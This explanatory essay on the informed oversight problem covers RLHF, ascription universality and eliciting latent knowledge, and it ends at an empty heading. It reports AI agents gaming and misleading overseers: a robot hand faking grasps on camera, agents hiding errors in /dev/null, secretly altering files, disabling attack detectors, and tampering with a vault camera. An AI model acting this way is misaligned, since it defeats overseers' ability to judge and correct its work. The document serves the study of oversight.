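# Partial observability of agent behavior and the informed oversight problem

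## What overseers see and what agents know

Developers train many AI systems by having an *overseer* judge what the systems do and rewarding the behavior that the overseer judges to be good. The overseer may be a person, another AI model, or people working with a model's help. The system being trained, called the *agent*, acts over several steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Overseers usually see only part of what an agent did and lack some of the information it used, so training an agent to satisfy them can reward work that only looks good. Researchers call the overseer's limited view *partial observability*. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, posed the broader *informed oversight problem* of how to reward an agent well when it may know something about its own output that the overseer does not.

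OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing joint work with DeepMind, describes an early case in which an agent learned to control a simulated robot hand. Its task was to grasp a ball. Human raters watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. The agent had no formula for a good grasp and learned to produce more of what the raters picked. It ended up placing the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand was holding nothing.

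The camera angle mattered because a video flattens three dimensions into two. Points along one line of sight land on the same spot in the image, so a hand closed around the ball can look nearly the same as a hand some way in front of it. The two differ only in depth, which the raters could not judge from the video. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

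The post's phrase "trick the evaluators" suggests more intent than is needed to explain the case. Training strengthened whatever motions the raters preferred, so the agent could have learned to hover without any notion of a rater or a camera. The post also doesn't report how often raters were fooled. Its one animation shows that the failure can occur, but is little evidence of how common it is.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses the hand example alongside one with no human rater. Designers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Learning a reward from human feedback partly addresses such mistakes, because people can often recognize a good outcome that they cannot specify. But a person judging from a video cannot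 distinguish outcomes that look the same in it.

### From comparisons to a trained agent

The robot hand was trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a loop.

The agent begins by acting more or less at random. Each run produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of environment states and agent actions. The software cuts segments out of these trajectories and shows them to a rater in pairs, as clips one to two seconds long. The rater prefers one clip, calls the two equally good, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the software drops the pair from the data. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to assign a number to each moment of behavior, so that the clip with the higher total tends to be the one the rater picked. The agent's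 *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize this predicted reward. As the policy changes, raters compare new clips, and the reward model learns from their answers.

The reward model scores nearly all of the agent's behavior in place of the human rater. Across their experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In one, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

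This 1% is sometimes the problem. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same events. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Gathering comparisons throughout training guards against this, because raters see the strange new behavior and can mark it down. It would not have fixed the robot hand, because new clips from the same camera would still have shown an apparent grasp, and the raters would have kept approving it.

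An appendix to the same paper gives a second example of something raters cannot see. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Torques do not show up on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was a sensible way to make the benchmark fair, but anyone who cared about torque, perhaps because it wears out motors, could not have used these clips to teach the agent to limit it.

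### What comparisons reveal when the rater sees everything

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

Here s and s′ are two trajectories, and G(s) is the *return* of s, its total value by the rater's true preferences. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. The positive number β measures how closely the rater's choices follow the difference in return.

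Suppose a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software for a user, produces two runs. Run A fixes a bug and has a return of 3. Run B leaves the code unchanged and has a return of 1. With β = 1, the rater prefers A with probability σ(2), or about 88%. A careless rater with β = 0.1 would prefer A only about 55% of the time. The rule is similar to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

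The rule can also be inverted, because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Someone who knows that β = 1 and that the rater picks A over B 88% of the time can conclude that A is worth 2 more than B. A third run, C, breaks another feature and has a return of 0. The rater prefers B to C about 73% of the time, which gives a difference of 1. The spacing of all three runs can be recovered from these two percentages, but their level cannot, because returns of 3, 1 and 0 predict the same choices as returns of 103, 101 and 100.

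*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the general result and credits it to Skalse and colleagues (2023). If the rater follows the Boltzmann rule and sees whole trajectories, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to one added constant. The constant changes every policy's average return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

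Doubling every return and halving β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot separate the scale of the returns from β. Rescaling the returns also does not change which policy is best. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes the scale of its learned reward as arbitrary and resets it to a fixed spread at regular intervals.

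So comparisons contain everything needed to find the best policy when the rater observes everything, but they may not when observation is partial. If a real grasp is worth 3 and a hover 0, but the two produce the same video, a rater can't tell them apart and picks each half the time. A choice probability of 50% implies a reward difference of zero, so the reward model learns to value the hover exactly as much as the grasp. More comparisons from the same camera only reinforce the error. If hovering is easier to learn, training is likely to settle on it.

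Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. They consider the rule an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model. They prove that partial observation can reward misleading or wasteful behavior in that model, and the result applies to many settings besides cameras.

### Three gaps

Today's agents do much of their work in terminals, browsers and code repositories, and an overseer can fall behind them in several ways.

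**Actions and states that the overseer never sees.** A user asks a coding agent to install a graphics driver. The installation fails, but the terminal shows no errors because the agent has redirected them to /dev/null, which discards whatever is sent to it on Unix-like systems. Lang and colleagues use this example because the user cannot tell whether the installation failed or was never attempted. This is partial observability in the strict sense, since the policy responds to the full state of the environment while the rater's feedback depends only on *observations*, the part of the trajectory that reaches the rater. Patience and expertise help little, because even an excellent engineer looking at the same terminal could not see the discarded errors.

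An overseer may see an agent's output without seeing the inputs and reasoning behind it. For example, a user asks for a faster database query. The agent reads a forum thread that recommends a change but warns that it loses records under heavy load, and the agent makes the change anyway. The user can inspect every edited line, but the edits don't show the warning or whatever reasoning led the agent to proceed despite it. Similarly, when ChatGPT searches the web, users rate its answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the pages it read. Lang and colleagues treat this case as partial observability too, which works because web pages are part of the environment and a model can include them in its state. Reasoning is harder to fit into such a model because it is a computation inside the agent, so even a complete recording of the environment would leave it out.

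An overseer may see what an agent produced without understanding it. For example, an agent might rewrite a payment system and hand over 2,000 lines of code with full logs. If one line mishandles two payments that arrive at the same moment, a reviewer could read that line and still approve it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this lack of capacity from a lack of access. In their example, a reader may have every step of an attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

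Training can make this last gap worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI agents that do safety research, argues that optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, because they reduce the agent's reward, and to leave the ones that reviewers miss. A reviewer's record of catching ordinary human bugs is therefore a poor guide to how well the same reviewer will catch a trained agent's mistakes, especially if, as the paper expects, agents make errors that do not resemble human ones. People may also be unable to evaluate some AI-generated arguments at all.

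The informed oversight problem covers all of these situations, because in each the agent may have information relevant to the value of its work that the overseer lacks. The remedies differ, and fixing one gap can widen another. Complete logs would expose the failed installation, but an overseer may miss an error in a log of ten thousand lines just as surely as one sent to /dev/null. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, raises the related difficulty that an overseer who is shown the agent's thought processes must then understand something about how the agent thinks.

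A model overseer can read ten thousand lines in full, which should help when the evidence is there and a person would have skimmed it, but it cannot read a log it isn't given. Lang and Forré cite two experiments in which the misled overseer was artificial. In Cloud and colleagues (2024), the overseer could not tell whether the agent had reached a good object, a diamond, or a bad one, a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator concluded that the agent had completed a checklist. A model overseer may also share the agent's blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training can make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people, and a judge built from the same model as the agent may well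 miss the same bug.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much these gaps matter in practice. Proofs show what training rewards when raters form beliefs and make choices in a specified way, but not how closely real raters fit that specification. In training experiments, researchers restrict what a rater sees or checks and record what the agent learns. In other experiments, they hold the agent's work fixed and vary how much of it a judge can see. Comparisons of coding agents' reports with their logs cover behavior outside these controlled setups. Possible remedies are harder to test, because the experimenter must know what the agent knew to tell whether the overseer found it out.

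## The argument that even a more capable overseer can be misled

Christiano's 2016 account of the informed oversight problem argues that an overseer can still end up rewarding bad work even when it is more capable than the agent it trains. Christiano's own plan for training advanced systems depended on a more capable overseer. In *iterated amplification*, a person works with many copies of the current agent, and this larger system oversees the training of the next agent, whose copies then assist the person in the following round. At every step, the overseer should be more capable than the agent in training.

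Agent A receives a task and produces an output y. Overseer B examines the output and gives it a score B(y), which becomes A's reward. B cares about the output's true value, U(y). Training searches for versions of A that earn high scores, and the aim is to score outputs so that an agent that maximizes its score also maximizes U as well as it can. Christiano focused on single outputs because the same difficulties, along with others, arise when an agent acts over many steps.

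B doesn't need to know U exactly. In Arbital's formal version, B(y) has to be an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict B's errors. If I_A stands for everything A knows when it settles on an output, the condition is:

E[B(y) | I_A] = E[U(y) | I_A] for every output y that A could choose

When this holds, the outputs A expects to score well are the ones it expects to be good. B could badly misjudge whether people will still read an essay in fifty years without harming A's incentives, as long as A didn't know either. Such oversight is imperfect but adequate, because A cannot exploit B's mistakes.

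The condition holds if B knows everything A knows and its score is its honest expectation of U. By the law of iterated expectations, A's best guess of B's score then equals A's own best guess of U. Christiano later tried to make the requirement that B's information include all of A's precise under the name *ascription universality*. Having more information than A isn't enough to meet this requirement, because A learns some things while producing y, and B could know many things that A doesn't and still lack one of them.

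### Copying one book out of ten thousand

Christiano's main example is plagiarism. B asks A to write an original critical essay and gives it access to a library. Suppose the library holds 10,000 books, and A opens one of them and rewrites its argument in new words. B reads a hundred times as fast as A and compares the essay with 100 books before scoring it. B has no clue where to look, so it finds the source 1% of the time.

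B may be a better writer and critic than A, but neither skill helps it find the book A copied. A needs only one book to copy from, while B must check all 10,000 to rule out copying. A therefore expects a high score for an essay it knows is worth little, and the condition fails.

Christiano also gave a toy model that doesn't involve essays. A and B can both query an *oracle* O, a function that returns a random-looking string for any input, but they can learn its values only one query at a time. Given a string z, B will accept any output except one of the form O(zxx), where zxx is z followed by two copies of some string x. So U(y) = 0 if y = O(zxx) for some x, and U(y) = 1 otherwise. An honest agent outputs a random string, which will almost never have the forbidden form if the oracle's answers are long enough. A cheating agent picks an x, queries the oracle once and outputs O(zxx).

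To catch the cheat, B has to try values of x until one matches. If x is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible values, and trying them all at a billion queries a second would take B about 40 trillion years. Any spot checks B can run will almost certainly find no match, so O(zxx) passes B's test even though its true value is 0.

A has no incentive to cheat in this model. The random string and the forbidden one earn the same reward, as the real grasp and the hover did, so B cannot reward honesty and A's choice depends on something else. In the library example, copying may be less work than thinking, and a copied essay may even score higher because a good author wrote the original.

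A can easily reveal some hidden facts to B. In one of Arbital's examples, B wants part of a Sudoku solution that fits some complete solution. A solves the whole grid and hands over a few squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions will differ from A's, so it cannot tell whether A's squares belong to a valid grid. A can show that they do by attaching the complete grid. In another example, B wants cat pictures that carry no secret messages. A could expose a picture that does carry one by showing how to decode it, but A has no comparably short way to show that a picture carries none.

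According to a comment on Arbital's entry, when only bad outputs have short proofs of their quality, the overseer has to find a way to elicit the arguments against an output. The agent knows those arguments, but they would reduce its reward. For example, an agent that plagiarized an essay can prove it by naming the book it copied, but an agent that wrote an original essay has no similarly short proof of originality.

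### Asking the agent to explain its work

Christiano considered several ways to get the missing fact to B. One is to build A out of parts that B can understand. If A reads books through an external memory, B can check which ones it opened and compare the essay with those, which raises the chance of detection from 1% to near certainty. In the oracle model, B would look at A's queries. These checks can fail if A has memorized its source. Training may have stored a book's argument in A's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and A can then reproduce the argument without opening anything. Developers could use only models whose inner workings B can follow, but they would probably give up a great deal of capability.

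Developers might instead train a separate model to explain A's essay to B. If this explainer sees only the essay, it has to search the same 10,000 books that B could not search successfully. It could do better if it knew what A knows about where the essay came from, but the original problem was how to get that knowledge from A.

This leaves A to explain itself, and it needs an incentive to do so candidly. Christiano considered training A to maximize B + λ × Info, where Info measures how much B learns about the output from A's explanation and λ is the weight given to Info. The invented scores below show what goes wrong.

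| What A does | B | Info | B + λ × Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Copies and hides it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Copies and discloses it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 + λ |

A earns the most from hidden copying when λ is below 0.7 and from disclosed copying when λ is above 0.7. A never earns the most by writing the original essay, because hidden copying always earns 0.3 more. Raising the reward for information therefore moves A from hiding bad work to producing bad work that gives it a lot to disclose.

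The failure depends on A having little to disclose about original work. If A could earn an Info of 0.5 for an honest essay, perhaps by handing over its notes and drafts, any λ between 0.6 and 0.8 would select the honest essay. With these scores, a suitable λ exists once honest work earns an Info above 3/7, or about 0.43. So the scheme could work on tasks like the Sudoku, where good work comes with its own evidence, but is unlikely to work where only bad work comes with evidence. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* outlines an experiment to study an agent's candor, in which the agent gives the overseer a copy of its own predictive network as an explanation and chooses how much noise to add to the copy.

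Another option is to separate the objectives, so that B's score trains the answer and Info trains only the explanation. Confession training, which rewards a model's answer and its later admission of faults separately, is a modern form of this idea. Separating the rewards removes the direct penalty for candor, but the effect depends heavily on when B gives its score. If B scores the essay before reading the explanation, copying still scores 0.9, and A can copy and admit it every time. If B scores the essay afterwards, copying that A can explain falls to 0.2, and training on the answer then favors forms of copying that the explanation fails to capture. Christiano thought that training one agent to both answer and explain would require a new approach.

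In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders proposed breaking the deadlock by giving B a memory. B scores each output before reading its explanation, using all the explanations it has read before, and rewards only information that is new to it. The first time A copies and explains how, it earns 0.9 for the essay and a further reward for the disclosure. The next time, B recognizes the trick, so the copied essay scores 0.2 and the explanation earns nothing. A's best choice is then the original essay, which scores 0.6. A also has no reason to save a trick for later, because training treats each output as a separate episode.

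Whether this works depends on what B can learn from a single confession. If A says "I copied chapter three of this book," B is protected against copying from that book but not from the other 9,999. A description of how A disguises its borrowings might help B catch many of them. Saunders acknowledged that some deceptions may have no explanation that generalizes in this way. A may also learn a trick well before it learns to explain it, and until then B will keep rewarding the trick with no sign that anything is wrong. A also gets little practice at explaining its tricks, because it is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation.

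### Making rare detection count

B's 1% chance of finding the source might also be enough as it is. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed punishing a detected offense in inverse proportion to the chance of detecting it. He took the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must be heavier when they are less certain.

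Suppose that B detects a forbidden output with probability p. If the output escapes detection, A gains g, and if B detects it, A pays a penalty L. Then A expects to receive

(1 − p)g − pL

which is negative whenever L > g(1 − p)/p. At a detection rate of 1% and a gain of 1, the penalty has to exceed 99. An agent that understands this will write the original essay and take its 0.6. B never has to become good at catching plagiarists, since any chance above zero will do on paper.

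The scheme assumes that B draws at random from a set of possible hints, which Saunders calls *advice*. In the library example, a piece of advice is a selection of books to compare with the essay. In a more general version, it might be a few locations in a record of A's memory. For every forbidden output, the set must contain at least one piece of advice that exposes it. Developers cannot meet this requirement simply by including every possible message, because some messages might convince B that an innocent essay is plagiarized. B must also know the detection probability or a lower bound on it. A lower bound is enough to deter known offenses, because it makes the penalty larger than necessary.

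The scheme also requires A to understand the reward it faces, which looks like its weakest point. An agent that plagiarizes in 1,000 training runs with a detection rate of 1% will be penalized about ten times and can learn from it. At a rate of one in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 such runs will include no penalty, and ordinary reinforcement learning will teach the agent to plagiarize. In the oracle model, a single random guess at x has a chance of about 10^−30 of exposing the cheat, so the penalty would have to be around 10^30, and no training run would contain it. The agent would have to infer that the penalty exists and act on that inference. Saunders states this assumption openly, but it means that his argument covers only agents that correctly calculate their expected reward, a narrower class than agents trained by reward.

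Even a well-meaning agent would respond to such penalties in unwelcome ways, because it cannot be sure that its own work is original. Saunders imagines a choice between writing about Shakespeare and writing about an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that A might repeat several of them by accident. Suppose the Shakespeare essay would score 0.8 and the blog essay 0.5, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that its Shakespeare essay unknowingly matches five books in the library. If it does, B's sample of 100 would include at least one of the five about 5% of the time. With a penalty of 99, this small risk lowers A's expected score by about 0.5, which makes the blog essay the better choice. The scheme also gives A a reason to prefer outputs whose faults, if any, would be especially hard to find.

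Saunders's revision ties the penalty to each output's detection probability, so that A's expected punishment depends on how likely the output is to be forbidden and no longer on how easily B would notice. This requires B to know how detectable each possible offense is. Saunders calls such exact knowledge unrealistic and uses lower bounds instead, which remove only part of the excess caution.

### Refusing what the overseer cannot understand

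Wei Dai, who has written on AI alignment and decision theory, doubted that the problem required such elaborate methods. In an online exchange with Christiano, he began by saying that he had never understood the motivation for the problem, because he did not see why it mattered whether an AI system could produce original art.

Christiano pointed to a later example with higher stakes. An agent is supposed to defend a computer network, and the overseer gives it a high reward whenever the network appears to have escaped attack. The agent searches for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude that no attack took place, which include both blocking attackers and disabling the mechanisms that would have revealed them. Even an overseer that watched every bit crossing the network could miss an attack, because harmful traffic can look innocuous to anyone who doesn't know what it does. Christiano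 noted that the same argument applies to an agent that is supposed to acquire resources and instead convinces its overseer that the resources are there.

Dai answered that if the overseer cannot understand why an action is good, it can give the action a low rating. An agent that wants to switch off a detector would then have to make a case for doing so. This would limit the agent to actions the overseer can understand, but amplification could later make the overseer more capable. Dai had assumed that Christiano wanted this kind of overseer. In Christiano's earlier proposal for *approval-directed agents*, the overseer rewards an action only if it can foresee good consequences, whereas in the network example it rewards apparent results after the fact.

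Christiano replied that refusing every action the overseer doesn't understand would sacrifice too much capability. Some actions work well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. For example, an agent might learn from a vast record of past intrusions that an odd combination of settings prevents them. The overseer would reject those settings because it couldn't tell why they work. By the time amplification had enabled it to understand them, a stronger agent would have found better settings that work for more obscure reasons. Developers who let their agents use such knowledge would have more capable systems, and Christiano wanted a method that could compete with theirs.

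Dai then asked why the overseer could not simply observe that an action works and approve it for that reason. Christiano answered that this restores the original danger, since the action may only appear to have worked, and the agent may know why it did not. He added that overseers cannot sort actions into those they understand and those they don't, because every action has some consequences that an overseer understands and others that it misses. This second point is a stronger objection to Dai's proposal than the appeal to competition. An overseer that applied the rule strictly would reject everything, and one that applied it loosely would approve actions whose harmful effects it has missed.

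Dai had suggested that the agent could submit a rationale with each action, but Christiano did not think explanations would close the gap in knowledge between agent and overseer. An overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the agent proposing it is a poor source for that. An opponent could argue the other side, as in the oversight method called *debate*, but whether debate works is still an open question. The agent may also know complicated regularities in its training data that no short hint could convey. When Dai proposed giving the overseer the same data, Christiano agreed that this made a solution conceivable, but saw no guarantee that the overseer would learn everything from it that the agent had.

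Dai also questioned the use of rewards, because an overseer more capable than the agent could demonstrate good actions for the agent to imitate. Christiano replied that giving up reinforcement learning would probably make the agent less capable, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. One of his examples from 2016 shows how imitation can fall short. An expert stacks blocks quickly, and the tower falls 1% of the time. A clumsier agent that copies the expert's speed knocks the tower over every time. The agent would do better to stack slowly, but the expert never demonstrates that. A reward for towers that stay up could teach the agent to slow down.

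Christiano and Dai came closest to agreeing about reasoning from past success. Christiano conceded that an overseer needs judgments like "actions of this sort have turned out well before", and that these judgments bring the risk back even when the overseer evaluates actions in advance. Dai observed that a person acting alone runs the same risk. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try several defenses, see that one stops the alarms, and use it everywhere, without realizing that it merely happens to confuse the detector. Dai was right that this mistake does not require a clever agent, but training tries vastly more options than a person would, so it is more likely to find a defense that confuses the detector. Christiano had made much the same point about overseers who use very powerful searches to choose their own actions.

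Dai also argued that any remedy that relies on reading the agent's thoughts could fail, because the agent may mislead its overseer without intending to. Training could favor reasoning about an unrelated topic because it happens to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates outputs. The overseer could then follow all of the agent's reasoning and find no plan to deceive it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training changes an agent gradually, so an overseer could go back through earlier versions, find the last one it could still oversee properly and retrain from there. Dai was not convinced that future training methods would always be so gradual.

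This objection limits how much an overseer can gain from access to an agent's knowledge. Access helps when the agent knows a relevant fact, such as the source of an essay, whether or not it intends to hide that fact, but it helps much less when the weakness is in the overseer's own judgment and the agent is unaware of it.

### Does all training by reward face this problem?

Christiano claimed that any approach that trains agents by reward has to solve the informed oversight problem. This is hard to dispute as a claim about guarantees. If the agent can tell that a bad output will score higher than a good one, a policy that maximizes the score will produce the bad output. The claim also applies to some forms of imitation. In one method, a model called a *discriminator* tries to tell the agent's work from a person's, and the agent trains to fool it. The discriminator can mistake a copied picture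 for an original too. Letting it look inside the agent would defeat the purpose, since it is not supposed to know whose work it is judging.

The argument does not hold for every task. A chess program's reward for winning is sound no matter what the program knows, because the rules determine who won. Problems arise when the reward depends on someone's judgment of quality and the agent has information that would change that judgment. Even then, training has to find an output that exploits what the judge doesn't know, and honest work may be easier to find. Christiano's argument includes no estimate of how often either condition holds, and the oracle model cannot provide one because it was designed to make checking hopeless.

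The resources needed to run a highly informed overseer are a smaller obstacle than they may appear. Dai asked how a method could compete if its overseer took far more resources to run than an ordinary reward function. Christiano answered that an overseer that takes ten times the resources of the agent is practical if it evaluates fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions, provided the agent can learn from such sparse feedback. The early experiments with human comparisons, which used far sparser feedback, give some reason to think it can.

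Christiano later remarked that informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem. Even with this change in his priorities, B still would not know which book A copied.

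## What it would mean for an overseer to know what the agent knows

Christiano's condition for sound oversight is that the overseer has all the information the agent has. This is hard to apply to a trained neural network because it doesn't come with a list of what it knows. With *ascription universality*, Christiano attempts to define the condition for any agent. An overseer has this property if its answers are better informed than any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the agent.

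Christiano assumes that the overseer answers questions, and he takes its answers as its beliefs. An agent may not answer questions, or may answer them misleadingly, so an observer has to infer its beliefs in other ways. One way is to look for beliefs that would make the agent's behavior sensible. For example, a chess program's sacrifices may make sense only if it believes a pawn is worth about three moves. Another way is to ask how the agent's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime. By this test, an agent that writes an essay by rewriting a book's argument knows what the book argues, since a different argument would have led to a different essay.

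These methods can disagree, and Christiano does not choose between them. The overseer's beliefs have to be at least as good as those that any reasonable method ascribes to the agent. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard work of finding the answer itself instead of relying on the agent's work. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be a mistake to credit the program with that belief.

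### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Being better informed cannot mean being more accurate on every question. A poorly informed agent will sometimes guess right, and learning a true fact can push some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E1 the overseer's and E2 the agent's. Then E1 *dominates* E2 if

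E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer thinks X is 0.3 and the agent thinks it is 0.9". "Nice" means roughly that the information concerns only finitely many of their estimates. The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is the observer's best estimate of what the overseer thinks X is. If the two are always equal, the observer never has a reason to depart from the overseer's view, even after hearing what the agent believes.

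In the library example, let X be 1 if the essay is original and 0 if the agent copied it. Suppose half of all such essays are copies, and the overseer compares this one with 100 of the 10,000 books and finds no match. The overseer's estimate of X rises from 0.5 to about 0.503. An observer who learns only this estimate will agree with it, so the equation holds. If the observer also learns that the agent believes the essay is a copy, the left side drops to about 0 while the right side stays at 0.503, so the overseer does not dominate the agent even though it made the best possible use of its evidence.

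Dominance would be enough to make the overseer's rewards sound. Suppose the overseer rewards each action a with its own expectation of the action's true value, E1[U(a)], and the agent has learned to choose whichever action earns more. If the agent chooses a1 over a2, then E1[U(a1)] is greater than E1[U(a2)]. Now let X be the difference U(a1) − U(a2), and let Φ include this fact along with anything else the observer learns about the agent's beliefs. Dominance gives

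E[U(a1) − U(a2) | Φ] = E[E1[U(a1)] − E1[U(a2)] | Φ] > 0

so the observer also expects a1 to be the better action. Without dominance, the agent's choice could itself be a bad sign. An agent might propose a computer design because it contains a backdoor that the overseer will overlook. An overseer that dominates the agent knows about any backdoor that the agent knows will work, and scores the design accordingly.

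This argument covers only choices that follow the overseer's rewards. After training, an agent might behave well until it learns that someone has factored a particular large number, and then do harm. The agent need not know that it would do this, so an overseer that knew everything the agent knew could still miss the danger.

Another weakness of the definition is that it depends on what the observer knows. An observer who knows little chemistry might expect good results from an AI system when a chemist could see a disaster coming. Christiano replied that if nothing we could learn about the two sets of beliefs would lead us to expect harm, the original reason for concern is gone. That may be a sensible standard for choosing research problems, but it does not show that the oversight will work. The definition is also stricter than necessary, because an observer who always defers to the overseer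 must think the overseer knows everything the observer knows, including facts the agent has never encountered. Christiano hoped that a better definition would not need an observer.

Christiano also left "reasonable" undefined, and called it the biggest source of informality in his account. The prime number test shows why it is difficult to define. The number 113,327 is necessarily prime, so it is unclear what the program "would have" done if it were not. The same behavior can also fit several combinations of beliefs and goals. A chess program that gives away its queen may have overlooked a threat, or it may be trying to lose.

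The most serious problem is that nobody has shown that any procedure has the property. No fixed overseer can dominate every possible agent, so the overseer's resources have to grow with the agent's. Christiano considered debates and large teams of people helped by AI, with access to the agent's training data and internal activity, and thought that none would qualify without further ideas. In one of his hard cases, a program finds a large matrix of numbers that meets certain constraints and reads off a single entry to predict whether the stock market will rise. If its forecasts are good, the other entries probably encode facts about the world too, but they are unlabeled, so an overseer would have to work out what each one stands for. There may also be no understandable explanation of why the method works.

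### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this translation problem in cases where there is little doubt about what the system knows. They do not formally define knowledge. Their examples concern plain physical facts, described in words whose use the system can predict. In these examples, some part of the system's computation tracks the fact and makes the system's predictions more accurate.

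In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model called the *predictor* receives a proposed series of actions and the first part of a video from the vault's camera, and predicts the rest of the video. Planning software tries many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of. Some of these action series would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, even though nothing in the video reveals it. This is its *latent knowledge*, information it uses but does not output.

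To access this knowledge, developers could add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label correct answers only in situations they understand, so the developers train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* uses the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

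| What happens to the diamond | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked video | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels. If the training data includes only situations like those in the first two rows, both reporters score perfectly, so the score doesn't favor the honest one. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator. If 1,000 training examples include ten hidden thefts that the labels miss, the direct translator loses points on those ten while the human simulator still scores perfectly.

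Better labels help only up to a point. A person could operate the vault in ways meant to fool other people, then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would fail on these examples. One that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would pass, but it would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also looked for features of the computation itself that training could penalize. One proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. Suppose the predictor simulates events in 100 steps and produces the video at the end. At step 40, a thief who has put a fake screen in front of the camera takes the diamond, and at step 90 the screen tears. The direct translator can answer "no" after step 40. The human simulator needs values from step 90 or later to determine whether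 a viewer will ever see a clue. Training could penalize each reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads. It would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Ignoring that second penalty, the translator is penalized for 40 steps and the simulator for at least 90, so training favors the translator, which is the honest reporter.

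The counterexample involves a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera at step 10 so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. The thief will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever tell. Whether the theft happens isn't settled until step 40, but it is already clear at step 10 that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A different dishonest reporter could stop as soon as it finds good reason to think either that the diamond is safe or that a viewer will believe it is. It would answer "yes" after ten steps and use less computation than the direct translator, provided that looking for such reasons takes less computation than the steps it saves.

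This reporter would also do well in training. As long as the labels are right, viewers' beliefs match the truth, so its shortcut causes no errors. If viewers' beliefs are sometimes settled before the facts are, the shortcut also saves computation, and the penalty meant to select the honest reporter selects this one instead. Christiano and colleagues do not estimate how often that would happen. They reject a method once they can describe one coherent situation in which it would produce a bad reporter, however unlikely.

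The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters during training for giving more varied answers, because a direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a perfectly hidden theft, while a human simulator gives the same answer for both. However, a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by adding randomness to its answers.

Counterexamples like these rule out guarantees, but they are weak evidence about what ordinary training would produce. Finding that out requires experiments on real models' internal activity. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at around 50%.

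### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

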